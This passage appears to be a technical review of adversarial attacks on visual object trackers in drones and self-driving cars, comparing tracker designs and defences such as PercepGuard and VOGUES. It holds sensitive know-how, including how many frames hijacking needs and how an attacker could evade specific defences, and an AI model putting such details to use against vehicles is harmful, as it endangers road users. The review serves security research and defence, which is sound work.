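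The researchers then tested the attack physically, using printed umbrellas and a drone they had built with a tracker they knew completely. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and stopping when the box had grown back to its original size. The drone came within half a metre in every trial with the staged patterns, against both MixFormer and one version of SiamRPN, but never came that close with the other patterns.

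This comparison is strong evidence for the staged design, because a pattern that always attracts the tracker to the same part of the umbrella should stop the drone early. The paper also reports a 100% success rate for getting the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but this means little because several trials started closer than that. Carrying the drone by hand also leaves out its obstacle sensors, speed limits and any checks in its flight software.

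Tests with three commercial drones included all of these. The researchers didn't know the drones' tracking software, and made ten flights with each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 80% |

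In one flight of the Mini 4 Pro, the controller's screen showed the tracking box on a small part of the umbrella. The drone was flying forwards at 5 metres a second and descending at 2.5. At that speed, it would cover 12 metres in just over two seconds. In separate demonstrations, the researchers caught the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella. They suspect that the two lighter models lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracker's state. They reported the problem to the manufacturers before publishing.

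The only umbrella that fooled the commercial drones had a pattern resembling a standing person, made for MixFormer and optimised without stages. This fits the tests between known trackers, where patterns optimised without stages scored 13.1% on average against a tracker they were not made for, and staged patterns scored 4.0%. The staged design, which pulls a drone closest, therefore depends most on knowing the drone's software.

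The optimisation's contribution is also unclear. An unoptimised picture of a small person on an umbrella might have some effect on these drones, but the table of commercial results doesn't include one for comparison. Such an effect would make little difference to the drone's owner, but it would mean that the attack needs less expertise than the paper suggests.

### Attacking the decision to skip computation

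A small drone has little computing power and battery capacity, so some newer transformer trackers skip part of the network when a frame looks easy. A small component called a gate computes a score $g$ from the current features $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} B(x) & \text{if } g(x) > \tau \\ x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$B$ is one transformer block. If the gate skips it, the features pass through unchanged. AVTrack makes up to ten such decisions per frame.

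Liang and colleagues designed an attack on these decisions, based on the observation that the output jumps at the threshold. Two inputs can be almost identical, but if one scores just above $\tau$ and the other just below, the network runs different blocks on them. The ratio of the change in output to the change in input has no upper limit there. The same holds for any yes-or-no decision, including SORT's minimum overlap. The practical threat depends on how often a small perturbation can push the score across the threshold.

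To make this happen often, they train a generator that adds a perturbation to each search region. Let $\ell_k$ be the score of gate $k$ relative to its threshold in the perturbed image, and let $\eta_k$ be $+1$ if the gate runs its block in the clean image and $-1$ if it skips it. The central part of the training reduces the average of

$$\eta_k\,\ell_k$$

over all gates and frames. A gate that stood at $+0.4$ moves towards negative values and skips its block, while one at $-0.2$ moves towards positive values and runs it. Other parts of the training distort the features and flatten the response map.

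The perturbation changes each colour value by at most 2.5% of its range, about 6 of 255 levels. Against AVTrack, it reversed fewer than 13% of decisions in blocks 2 to 5, but 89.3% from block 6 onwards. The researchers attribute this to small errors that grow from block to block until they cross a threshold. In more than 90% of frames, at least six decisions changed.

The effect on precision was severe for two of the three trackers tested:

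| Tracker | DTB70, clean | DTB70, attacked | UAV123, clean | UAV123, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVTrack | 84.3% | 16.1% | 84.8% | 11.6% |
| SGLATrack | 84.4% | 11.1% | 84.9% | 17.7% |
| LGTrack | 84.0% | 47.7% | 83.9% | 48.2% |

Liang and colleagues say LGTrack's loss is smaller partly because it makes skipping decisions for only three blocks. They also tested the idea by removing the part of the training that reverses the gates. Without that part, AVTrack's precision on DTB70 fell to 52.7% instead of 16.1%, so more than half of the damage depended on it.

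These results show that the gates are a weakness, but not that they are the main reason AVTrack is easy to fool. RTAA does not target the gates, yet it lowered precision on DTB70 to 19.0%, almost as far as the new attack did. The new attack's clearest advantage is speed. Running the generator alongside the tracker reduced the frame rate from 79.5 to 62.5 frames a second, which adds only about 3.4 milliseconds a frame.

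That is fast enough for live video, but the generator changes the search region inside the tracking software, and training it requires full knowledge of the tracker. The scores come from recorded benchmark videos, so they don't show what a drone would do when its tracker fails. The drone might hover, follow the wrong object or hand control back to its pilot, depending on its flight software.

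## Which tracker designs are harder to fool

The same setting can protect a tracker from one attack and expose it to another. If a tracker keeps the tracks of lost objects for a long time, an attacker can't easily make it drop a car's track by hiding the car, but a hijacked track also lasts longer. Any comparison of trackers therefore has to specify the attack, the number of attacked frames and what counts as success.

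### Hit count and reserved age

The problem is clearest in the reserved age $R$ and the hit count $H$. The table compares the two settings that Jia and colleagues tested, at 30 frames a second. The first three rows depend on $R$ and the last three on $H$.

| What the attacker wants | R = 5, H = 2 | R = 60, H = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a car's track by hiding the car | 5 frames | 60 frames |
| Keep a stray track alive after a hijacking | 0.17 s | 2 s |
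| Fill the tracker with false tracks, at 100 boxes a frame | up to 500 | up to 6,000 |
| Create a track where there is no object | 2 frames | 6 frames |
| Keep a hijacked car out of the tracks | 0.07 s | 0.2 s |
| Stop a car from ever getting a track | hide it in 1 frame of 2 | hide it in 1 frame of 6 |

A long $R$ helps the defender only in the first row, and a high $H$ only in the fourth. Hiding a vehicle, or keeping a hijacked one out of the tracks, can cause a collision, while stray and invented tracks mostly cause unnecessary braking. A designer who fears collisions more than needless stops should therefore prefer a long $R$ with a low $H$, and limit the number of stored tracks separately, because the overload that SlowTrack exploits grows with $R$. These settings also let more of the detector's ordinary mistakes become tracks, so the car may brake for nothing even when nobody is attacking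 it.

A higher $H$ also slows some identity attacks. When Zhou and colleagues surrounded pedestrians with false boxes, their success rate against ByteTrack rose sharply once the attack lasted two frames, because ByteTrack confirms a new track at its second detection. With $H = 6$, the attacker would presumably have to keep the false boxes in place for about six frames.

A tracker could give each track its own reserved age, the number of frames it keeps the track without a matching detection. Ma and colleagues suggest managing unmatched tracks more strictly, for instance with a confidence score for each track, but they didn't test this. The score would have to react to recent events, such as a last box at the very edge of the permitted range, and not just reward a long history, because a hijacked track has been reliable until the attack. The tracker would then also drop the tracks of real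 cars sooner if they swerved just before a lorry hid them.

### Minimum overlap

Trackers also differ in the smallest IoU at which they match a box to a track. Zhou and colleagues varied the size and position of their false boxes on the MOT17 pedestrian videos. The table shows how often identities changed for each overlap between the planned false box and the real one, with a range where they tried several arrangements with the same overlap.

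| Overlap with the real box | ByteTrack (minimum 0.1) | SORT (minimum 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 88–95% | 12–24% |
| 0.23 | 93% | 49% |
| 0.28 | 84% | 71% |
| 0.36 | 82–94% | 81% |
| 0.43 | 85% | 78% |
| 0.64 | 74% | 72% |

SORT looks far more robust than ByteTrack in the first row but about as weak in the last row. Its stricter minimum stops attackers who use small boxes, but an attacker who knows the minimum only has to enlarge the boxes. Some attacks succeeded even below SORT's minimum, probably because the detector didn't place the false boxes exactly as planned.

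The stricter minimum made no difference against hijacking, which succeeded about 68% of the time on MOT17 against both trackers. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the permitted distance cancels out.

### Measurement noise

A high measurement noise setting weakens the effect of a false box on the track, but it also delays the response to a real change of speed. The next table shows this trade-off for two attackers, using the simplified fixed-gain filter from the hijacking example. One attacker places a single false box and then only hides the car, while the other places a new false box in every frame, each as far from the current prediction as the tracker allows.

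| Gains (position, velocity) | One false box, then hiding | A false box in every frame | Time to register 90% of a real change of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 | 1 frame | 1 frame | 4 frames |
| 0.5, 0.2 | 3 frames | 2 frames | 5 frames |
| 0.2, 0.05 | 17 frames | 4 frames | 9 frames |

Low gains seem to protect well against the first attacker, who needs 17 frames instead of one. The second attacker needs only four, although by then the false box is a full car's width away from the car, where a patch has less influence. Low gains also make the tracker respond five frames later when a car ahead really brakes or swerves, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres in that time.

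The experiments suggest that the protection is even weaker in practice. Jia and colleagues needed to attack two to three frames on average across the usual range of noise settings. Ma and colleagues attacked Apollo's tracker at settings of 0.1, 1 and 10, and report 99.4% success with three of their four detectors, which corresponds to 179 of 180 runs. Zhou and colleagues multiplied SORT's noise by factors from 0.01 to 100, and the success rates of hijacking and of their own attack never fell far below 50%.

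Raising a tracker's measurement noise setting does too little against hijacking to justify much delay in recognising real braking, partly because the filter's gains fall proportionally less than the noise variance rises. Once a constant-velocity filter has settled and its gains are low, a hundredfold increase in the variance reduces the position gain only about threefold and the velocity gain about tenfold. A high noise setting also helps an attacker who stops suddenly.

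### Four trackers under the same attack

*ControlLoc* provides the most direct comparison of tracker designs in its digital tests, where Ma and colleagues attacked each of four trackers 160 times. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the last two columns give the average number of frames a successful attack needed.

| Tracker | Successful hijackings | Rate | Frames, BDD100K | Frames, KITTI |
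|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tracker | 155 of 160 | 96.9% | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| StrongSORT | 156 of 160 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| BoT-SORT | 158 of 160 | 98.8% | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| ByteTrack | 159 of 160 | 99.4% | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Ma and colleagues call Apollo's tracker the most robust of the four, but the best and worst results differ by only four runs. The attack failed 12 times in total. If all four trackers were equally vulnerable, 12 independent failures would be spread at least this unevenly by chance about 40% of the time. But the runs weren't independent, because every combination of detector and tracker was tested on the same clips, with only ten for each dataset and direction of attack.

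Whether the attack failed depended more on the detector than on the tracker. With YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, the attack succeeded in all 320 runs, so none of the four trackers stopped it when the attacker controlled the detector well. All 12 failures occurred with Apollo's detector or YOLOX. In one set of ten clips with YOLOX, the attack failed once against each tracker. These four failures seem to come from a single clip in which the patch did not produce the box the attacker needed, but the published averages are not enough to confirm this.

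Apollo's tracker took the most frames to hijack in seven of eight comparisons on BDD100K, but this advantage mostly disappears on KITTI. Each extra frame also delays the attack by only a thirtieth of a second, and road tests against Apollo's own detector and tracker had a 79% attack success rate.

### Noise that adapts to confidence

Ma and colleagues describe StrongSORT as more robust than BoT-SORT and ByteTrack, and think this is probably because its Kalman filter gives confident boxes more weight. Their table gives little support for the robustness claim, since the attack success rates for StrongSORT and ByteTrack differ by only three runs, and successful attacks took fewer frames on StrongSORT than on any other tracker.

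The mechanism could also make StrongSORT easier to fool. The attack raises the confidence of the false box by design, so StrongSORT gives that box more weight than a fixed filter with the same preset would, and the track leaves the car sooner. This would explain the low frame count better than it explains the four failures.

Adapting the noise to the detector's confidence helps when the boxes are accurate, and it probably helped StrongSORT in Wang and colleagues' tests with real pedestrians. It is therefore reasonable against deceptive movement but risky against a patch. A safer version might cap the weight of any single box, whatever its confidence, but the cap would also slow the tracker's response to real manoeuvres.

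### Detectors without anchors

Averaged over the four trackers, the hijacking rate was 95.1% with YOLOX, 97.6% with Apollo's detector and 100% with YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. Ma and colleagues suggest that YOLOX is harder to hijack because it is anchor-free, meaning it predicts boxes directly instead of adjusting preset shapes. YOLOX also resisted the older patch method of Jia and colleagues better, with a success rate of 8.3% compared with 24.8% for the other three detectors.

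YOLOX's greater resistance to the attack may come from something other than its lack of anchors. It was the only anchor-free detector in the comparison, and it differs from the rest in other ways too. *ControlLoc* also uses different rules to choose which boxes to create and erase when a detector has no anchors, and those rules may work less well.

Results from pedestrian tracking are evidence against any general protection. Zhou and colleagues ran both SORT and ByteTrack with YOLOX and still changed 78–85% of identities on MOT17 by altering the whole image. The choice of detector clearly matters, and Wu and colleagues also found that YOLOv4 withstood flooding better than YOLOv3, but an attack success rate of 95% leaves very little protection. Ma and colleagues' comparison also leaves out two-stage detectors, which first propose regions of the image and then classify them.

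### Appearance features

Appearance features should help against false boxes, because a box beside a person shows mostly background. Two studies compared FairMOT, which uses such features, with ByteTrack, which normally doesn't, and ranked them in opposite orders.

In the tests by Lin and colleagues, hijacking worked better against FairMOT on all three sets of videos:

| Videos | FairMOT | ByteTrack |
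|---|---|---|
| 2DMOT15 | 92.9% | 81.9% |
| MOT17 | 79.2% | 67.5% |
| MOT20 (dense crowds) | 84.0% | 58.7% |

However, FairMOT was much harder to fool than ByteTrack with the four false boxes used by Zhou and colleagues. The supplement to their study reports a success rate of only 4.65% against FairMOT on MOT17, whereas the main paper reports 85% against ByteTrack.

The difference lies mainly in the timing and length of the attacks. Zhou and colleagues attacked for three frames at a fixed point in each clip. When the attack stopped, FairMOT's slowly changing record of each person's appearance still matched the right person best. Lin and colleagues attacked for up to 20 frames and started only when another person's box partly overlapped the target's. The track could then switch to the neighbour's box, and the features of two overlapping people are hard to tell apart. In one of their examples,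 the target's track at times resembled the wrong person more closely even in unaltered video. FairMOT and ByteTrack also use different detectors, so neither study isolates the effect of appearance.

Appearance features seem to slow the attacker down. In one test against FairMOT on MOT17, Lin and colleagues limited the attack to five frames. It succeeded 51.1% of the time when it altered only the boxes, 38.5% when it altered only the features, and 63.4% when it altered both. With 20 frames, altering only the boxes was enough for a 90% success rate, so an attacker with enough time can ignore the features.

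The best evidence for driving is the hijacking of StrongSORT, which lost 156 of 160 tracks despite using appearance features. These features also give attackers another target. *BankTweak* planted false features in the stores that DeepSORT and StrongSORT keep. Appearance features help most against brief attacks on people who look different from one another and stand apart.

Lin and colleagues point out that offline trackers, which process a recording as a whole, can correct a wrong match later. This might help investigators searching surveillance footage, but a self-driving car has to act before the correction is made.

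### Observation-centred updates

After a gap in detections, OC-SORT gives more weight to detected positions than to the filter's predictions. Wu and colleagues found it about as accurate as StrongSORT with the same detector, even though it doesn't need an extra network for appearance. They conclude that better classical components can improve tracking without adding another network to attack. This reasoning is sound for attacks on appearance features, but OC-SORT's design didn't help against their own attack, which flooded the detector and left the four trackers within about two points of one another on HOTA.

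OC-SORT might resist hijacking better because it tries to match unmatched tracks a second time, using their last detected positions. In the earlier example, the false box is shifted 50 pixels from the car's real box, which is 100 pixels wide. When the real box returns, it overlaps the predicted box too little to match. But its IoU with the last detected box, which is the false one, is 0.33. This is above OC-SORT's minimum of 0.3, so the car would get its old track back at once.

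An attacker could get around this by pushing the track against the car's drift in the image. If the false box is 53 pixels behind the car and the car moves on by 4 pixels in the next frame, the overlap falls to 0.27 and the second chance fails too. A second false box, further out than the first, would have the same effect. The rule should therefore undo some short hijackings, but not those by an attacker who plans for it. This conclusion rests only on calculation, because neither Ma and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues included OC-SORT in their hijacking tests, and Wu and colleagues didn't test hijacking.

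OC-SORT showed no clear advantage against deceptive movement. It passed on the attacker's identity in 69–92% of simulated pedestrian runs, and it had the highest rate of the trackers tested in the small test with real cars.

### Networks that detect and track together

FairMOT uses one network for boxes and appearance but still relies on a Kalman filter and the Hungarian algorithm. CenterTrack takes two neighbouring frames as input and predicts how far each object has moved between them, so it needs no Kalman filter. Zhou and colleagues tested CenterTrack against hijacking as well as their own attack. Hijacking changed 25% of its identities on MOT17 and 37% on MOT20, compared with 58–68% for SORT and ByteTrack.

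This is some evidence that a tracker without a stored velocity is harder to hijack, but CenterTrack faced only one attacked frame, while the other two trackers faced three. CenterTrack also lost about 75% of identities after a single frame with four false boxes. Even without an attack, it missed 29% of the pedestrians on MOT17, compared with 16% for SORT and 18% for ByteTrack. A developer who chose it would lose a lot of ordinary accuracy for a limited gain in security.

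Transformer trackers combine detection and tracking most fully, using one network to detect objects and carry their identities forward. Bouzidi and colleagues argue from this design, not from tests, that hijacking does not apply to these trackers, but a false box might still mislead the network in another way. They did test attacks on the networks' memory and track queries, and the damage varied greatly between trackers.

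Their HOTA scores do not show whether transformers are safer than SORT or ByteTrack overall, because HOTA also counts missed objects, whereas Zhou and colleagues and Lin and colleagues measured how many tracks switched to a different object. A fair test would run the same patch on the same number of frames against both kinds of tracker and measure how long each takes to recover the right car.

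## Defences that check tracks for consistency

No tracker setting stops hijacking on its own, so several research groups have proposed running a check alongside the tracker to look for contradictions. For example, a false box may pull a car's track to the left while the car's wheels and bumper are still where they were. The proposals look for different contradictions, and most target attacks other than hijacking.

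At least one early design excludes hijacking by definition. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) describes a check that counts a disturbance as an attack only if it lasts longer than the reserved age $R$, because the tracker absorbs shorter ones. Trackers do mostly absorb short runs of missing boxes, but a hijacking needs only about three frames.

### Comparing an object's class with its movement

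In 2023, Man, Muller and colleagues presented PercepGuard in *That Person Moves Like A Car*. It defends against attacks that make the detector misclassify an object. For example, an attacker might display a pattern on a screen on the back of a car to make the detector label the car a person, so that the vehicle behind brakes on a motorway. But the box around the car is still wide and moves with the traffic.

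PercepGuard feeds the boxes of each track into a small recurrent network, which updates a running summary $g$ with every new box $b$:

$$g_i = f_\theta(b_i,\, g_{i-1})$$

A final layer turns the summary into a probability for each class, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the most likely class differs from the detector's. Man and colleagues found that five frames are enough, which they say take 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their videos have only five frames a second, so five frames cover about a second of movement. At 30 frames a second, the network would have much less movement to judge by.

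On the BDD100K driving videos, PercepGuard detected over 99% of attacks that caused a car to be classified as a person, with false alarms on 5% of unaltered tracks. In the CARLA simulator, the false-alarm rate was 8%. In road tests with a screen or a projector, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks.

Attackers who know about the defence can also make the box tall and narrow, like a person's. With the largest patch, this lowered the detection rate on BDD100K to 85.7%. Man and colleagues therefore gave the network two more inputs, the speed of the self-driving car and the object's speed relative to it. A tall box that keeps up with a fast car is unlikely to be a pedestrian. They then tested it against attackers who could also falsify these inputs:

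| Sensors the attacker controls | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| All three | 72.7% |

Some of the rise from 85.7% to 99.4%, which the paper attributes to the extra inputs, may come from an easier task. The first figure comes from real videos with five classes of object, and the second from a simulator with three.

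PercepGuard did less well in an independent test. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, built 147 sequences in which an attack made the detector classify cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard had an F1 score of 0.781, while the rival scored 0.812 to 0.834. For comparison, a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would give an F1 score of about 0.97 on a test set that is half attacks and half clean tracks.

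### Checking that an object's parts are still inside its box

*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) comes from the team behind the projector attack AttrackZone and, unlike PercepGuard, targets hijacking directly. It uses a second network, a pose estimator, to find an object's visible parts, such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumper. It then draws a box around each set of parts and compares it with the tracker's boxes. A parts box and a tracker box can form a pair if their IoU is at least 0.5. For each class separately, VOGUES looks for a one-to-one pairing of all tracked objects with all sets of parts, and raises an alarm if there isn't one.

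This limit is stricter than the minimum overlap most trackers use for matching. For a car 100 pixels wide, VOGUES rejects a track that is more than 33 pixels off, while a tracker with a minimum IoU of 0.3 allows almost 54. In the earlier hijacking example with the higher gains, the first false box moves the track by 40 pixels. This lowers the track's IoU with the real car to 0.43, so VOGUES would raise an alarm in the first frame. With the lower gains, the IoU is 0.60 after one frame and 0.48 after two, so the alarm would come in the second frame, before the track has detached from the car. Both results assume that the patch doesn't also mislead the pose estimator.

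Muller and colleagues tested VOGUES with the single-object tracker DaSiamRPN, on driving videos and on pictures of pedestrians. In the digital tests, VOGUES detected 99.49% of hijackings involving pedestrians and 100% of those involving vehicles. The rates were identical for three other kinds of attack, because none of them disturbed the pose estimator. The figures therefore mainly measure how reliably the pose estimator finds an object's parts. The simulated hijackings also moved the track by 200 pixels, much further than a real hijacking does in its first frame.

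In tests with a real projector, VOGUES detected all 16 hijackings of pedestrians' boxes and 30 of 33 involving vehicles. False alarms occurred in 1.78% of driving samples and 2.98% of surveillance samples. The whole check ran at 23 frames a second on a laptop.

An attacker who knows about VOGUES has to move the parts along with the box. A second stage makes this harder by predicting how the parts should move from frame to frame and rejecting implausible poses. The paper reports that attacks need to be 49.9% stronger to get past both stages, but its abstract gives the figure as 30 times stronger. The 49.9% may be the size of the disturbance itself rather than an increase over ordinary attacks, because the paper also reports that these attacks changed each pixel by an average of 127 out of 255 levels, which is 49.9% of the full range.

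A change that large is easy to see, and it is difficult to produce with a projector. When Muller and colleagues limited changes to surfaces that a projector could reach but did not limit brightness, 85% of the attacks still evaded VOGUES and achieved their aim. When they used their actual projector, VOGUES detected every adaptive attack that moved the box or changed the class. They estimate that the attacker would need a 9,000-lumen projector, which costs about $13,000, and a far more powerful one in daylight.

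### Why a hijacked car passes as a car

Ma and colleagues ran the bounding boxes from their hijacking attack through PercepGuard, and it missed 98.8% of the attacks. That would be 79 of 80 runs if they used all 20 BDD100K clips with each of four combinations of detector and tracker. Muller and colleagues had already found that PercepGuard detected none of their own hijackings. They got the same result with SCEME, which checks whether the objects in a scene normally appear together, and KEMLP, which applies logical rules about objects.

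A third test, in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), used an attack that shifts boxes slightly to mislead the network that forecasts other vehicles' movements. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. At its false-alarm rate of 5%, it should raise about 20 false alarms in 400 unaltered tracks, so the four flags are no evidence that it detected the attack.

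These failures follow from PercepGuard's design. A hijacked car keeps its correct label, and if its track drifts into the next lane, it looks like a car changing lanes. PercepGuard also assigns each track to one of a fixed set of classes. If a path is unusual for a car but even more unusual for a bus or a pedestrian, "car" remains the best match and PercepGuard raises no alarm. If the network has processed several seconds of the car's track, three unusual frames may do little to change its running summary.

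Ma and colleagues attribute the result to the false movement following normal vehicle motion patterns. This is hard to reconcile with the hijacking example, where the higher gains give the track of a car 1.8 metres wide a sideways speed of almost 40 km/h in a single frame. Reaching that speed from rest in a thirtieth of a second takes an acceleration of over 30 g. PercepGuard misses the jump because it tests only which class fits the movement best, not whether the movement is physically possible.

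A direct limit on acceleration should make hijacking much harder. Suppose the tracker rejected any sideways acceleration above 3 metres per second squared, a fairly brisk manoeuvre for a car. The attacker would then need about 0.8 seconds, or 24 frames, to move the track by the 54 pixels that detach it from the car. Controlling a detector for 24 frames in a row is much harder than controlling it for three. But boxes jitter even without an attack. If a box shifts back and forth by two pixels from one frame to the next, the car seems to accelerate at about 65 metres per second squared. The check would have to smooth the boxes first or allow for the jitter, and an attacker could use that allowance to move the track faster.

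### Attributes, interactions and frame-to-frame checks

Yu, Li and colleagues designed *PhySense* to detect misclassification in autonomous vehicles quickly enough for use on the road. It checks an object's fixed attributes, behaviour and interactions with other objects, and can also correct the detector's classification. For example, an object classified as a pedestrian would fail more than one of these checks if it had the texture of a car and moved in line with other cars.

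In tests by Ma and colleagues, hijacking evaded PhySense in 89.16% of cases. They say that the patch barely changes the car's attributes and that the car's false behaviour remains plausible. They give no false-alarm rate for this test, so it is unclear how many of the alarms in the other 11% of cases were responses to the attack. The result is still poor for a check that uses three sources of evidence, but Yu and colleagues set out to detect misclassification, not hijacking.

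Ma and colleagues also argue that two defences from 2024, which they did not test, cannot reliably detect hijacking, because the false track moves smoothly and continuously. VisionGuard checks for inconsistencies between consecutive frames to detect physical adversarial patterns. PhyScout checks for conflicts in space and time that reveal a spoofed sensor.

That argument is weaker than their measurements. The attack begins with the car's box jumping sideways by up to half its width, though the track may look smooth after that. When the attack ends, the real car reappears beside its stray track, so there are now two cars where there was one. Both events are inconsistencies between frames. Testing would be needed to show whether VisionGuard or PhyScout detects them, since that depends on their thresholds.

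Attackers can also anticipate consistency checks. Xie and colleagues designed their umbrella attack on drones to keep the false boxes consistent in space and time, so that the boxes would not reveal the attack. A defence that detects today's attacks may therefore do worse against attacks designed to evade it.

### False alarms in traffic

VOGUES also did badly in the hijacking study, but because of false alarms. When Ma and colleagues applied it to multi-object tracking, it flagged an attack in 95.0% of cases where there was none, averaged over a range of score thresholds. They attribute this to mismatches between the pose estimator and the tracker, which are much more likely when there are many objects to match.

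VOGUES raises an alarm for the whole scene if a single object lacks a partner. Suppose the pose estimator and the tracker agree on each object with probability $q$, independently of the others. For $n$ objects, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - q^n.$$

With 20 cars in view, the two need to disagree on only about one car in seven to produce a false alarm in 95% of scenes. Even if they agreed on 98% of cars, a third of scenes would have a false alarm. PercepGuard has the same problem to a lesser degree. If 5% of tracks cause a false alarm and the errors are independent, a scene with 20 tracks has a 64% chance of at least one.

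The tracker's normal rules can cause further mismatches. A car hidden behind a lorry keeps its track even though none of its parts are visible, and a car that has just come into view may have visible parts before its track is confirmed. If VOGUES compares the parts with confirmed tracks, the numbers differ in both cases and it raises an alarm.

Checking each track separately would confine an error to one object. Muller and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a continuous score, and having the car drive more cautiously after one alarm and hand control to a human after several in a row. Ma and colleagues also think consistency checks are promising if designers can reduce the mismatches. They report VOGUES's false alarms but not how many hijackings it detected, so its central idea may still work for multi-object tracking.

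### Cleaning the image before detection

A simpler defence is to disrupt the adversarial pattern before the image reaches the detector. Ma and colleagues tried five methods with Apollo's detector and tracker: JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, random noise, median blur and a filter that averages similar-looking areas. Median blur stopped some attacks, especially at high strength, but not all of them, and it made the detector less accurate on unaltered images.

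Median blur replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a small square around it. A 7-by-7 square removes lines up to three pixels wide because they fill less than half of it. This destroys fine detail in a patch, but also the outlines of distant cars and pedestrians. The patches in *ControlLoc* are smooth by design, so a weak blur probably leaves much of their pattern intact.

An attacker who knows about the filter can include it when computing the patch, as in the latency tests with a projector. Muller and colleagues list this as a general weakness of smoothing.

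In 2020, Shuai Jia and colleagues proposed defending single-object trackers by adding noise to the image to cancel the attacker's disturbance. Muller and colleagues object that this assumes an attack is always happening. On clean video, the added noise can pull the tracker's box off its target. They also say that the method relies on the attacker's pattern appearing in each frame exactly as computed, which rarely happens with a projector in a real street. A detector that switches the correction on only during an attack might solve the first problem, but the tracker would then depend on the detector's accuracy.

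Adversarial training adds attacked examples to a network's training data, so it changes the network rather than the image. The LiDAR study that tested PercepGuard applied this to Trajectron++, a network that forecasts vehicles' paths. Ten extra rounds of training reduced the study's measure of attack success only from 40% to 35%. In clean scenes, the average error at the end of the forecast rose slightly, from 2.18 to 2.22 metres.

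Designers could train a single-object tracker in the same way, on search regions that contain a false target. The remaining errors would matter more than in a forecast, because each wrong box also moves the next search region. A tracker that resisted most false targets could still drift off the real target if a few succeeded in consecutive frames.

### Why a certified detector does not certify a track

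Certified defences come with a mathematical proof, typically that a patch below a certain size cannot change a particular property of the network's output, wherever the attacker places it. Ma and colleagues consider these methods too slow for a car and found none that covers a complete detection and tracking system. Muller and colleagues add that certified defences against patches have worked only in digital tests.

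Besides speed, another obstacle is that a proof for a detector usually concerns a single frame. It might guarantee that the detector still reports some box overlapping the car. In the hijacking example, the false box has an IoU of 0.33 with the car, so it could satisfy that guarantee while pulling the track away from the car.

To certify a track, a proof would have to limit the errors that build up over several frames. The simplified filter from the hijacking example shows what this involves. Suppose a proof limits a false box to at most $e$ pixels from the real one, and limits the whole attack, including the frames with no box, to $m$ frames. For an attack with one false box, the real box still matches afterwards if

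$$(k_p + m\,k_v)\,e < d,$$

where the gains $k_p$ and $k_v$ and the largest accepted shift $d$ are as before. With gains of 0.5 and 0.2 and a limit of 54 pixels, a three-frame attack fails if the false box is less than 49 pixels off. For a ten-frame attack, the error would have to stay below 22 pixels.

A guarantee that the detector will find the car provides neither limit. Even with both limits, the proof would have to cover the boxes of neighbouring cars, because those boxes compete for the same tracks.

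### Being stricter with unmatched tracks

Ma and colleagues see more promise in the stricter handling of unmatched tracks mentioned earlier, which is still untested. Such a rule could use the end of a hijacking, when the stray track loses its box and, in the same frame, an unmatched box of the same size appears where the track would have been without the attack. A tracker that had saved its estimates from a few frames earlier could compare the new box with them. In the example with the stationary car, the saved track predicts the car's position exactly, whereas the hijacked track has an IoU of only 0.25 with it. The tracker could then restore the old track at once, which would remove the stray track and resume tracking the real car without the wait of $H$ frames.

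The same pattern can occur in normal traffic. For example, a car may pull out of its lane and disappear behind a lorry, revealing another car of similar size in front of where it had been. The rule would give the second car the first one's track and leave the hidden car untracked. A more cautious version would confirm the returning box immediately but keep the unmatched track at a lower level of trust, so that the planner slows the vehicle without an emergency stop. This would help most against move-out attacks. It would also confirm more of the detector's ordinary mistakes as objects, and Ma and colleagues leave such errors in normal driving to future work.

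## What is known about production vehicles and sensor fusion

Production cars run closed software, and many combine cameras with radar or LiDAR. The road tests of hijacking and identity transfer involved neither closed software nor sensor fusion, because the researchers filmed real scenes and ran the recordings through Apollo or published research trackers. Ma and colleagues did not test *ControlLoc* on a commercial car, and they acknowledge earlier evidence that adversarial attacks generally have little effect on commercial systems.

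Ma and colleagues still see a risk, because commercial systems seem to work in similar ways. They say the robotaxi company Zoox uses a detector followed by multi-object tracking, and they cite an article about a Tesla patent that describes a short-term memory for hidden objects. But for a hijacking to work, the system would also have to accept a displaced box as the continuation of an existing track, and they don't show that Tesla's does.

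### Altered signs and four commercial cars

The evidence on traffic signs is better. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs. The researchers didn't know the cars' own networks, so they took three published methods for hiding signs and computed a pattern for each on two public detectors. They tried each of the 30 combinations of pattern, sign and car three times.

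The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations, both of which involved hiding a stop sign from the same car, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported against models the attacks were not designed for.

The 84 failures across 28 combinations are good evidence that these attacks seldom carry over, but the three attempts at each combination are weak evidence about that combination alone. An attack that works 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row in 6% of cases. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too confident, because they count all sales of five brands but tested only one model from each of four brands.

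Earlier successes against commercial cars may not generalise either. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that its signs consistently fooled a commercial system. One of the three methods in the later study had also fooled an unnamed car in its original tests, but it fooled none of the four cars that study tested.

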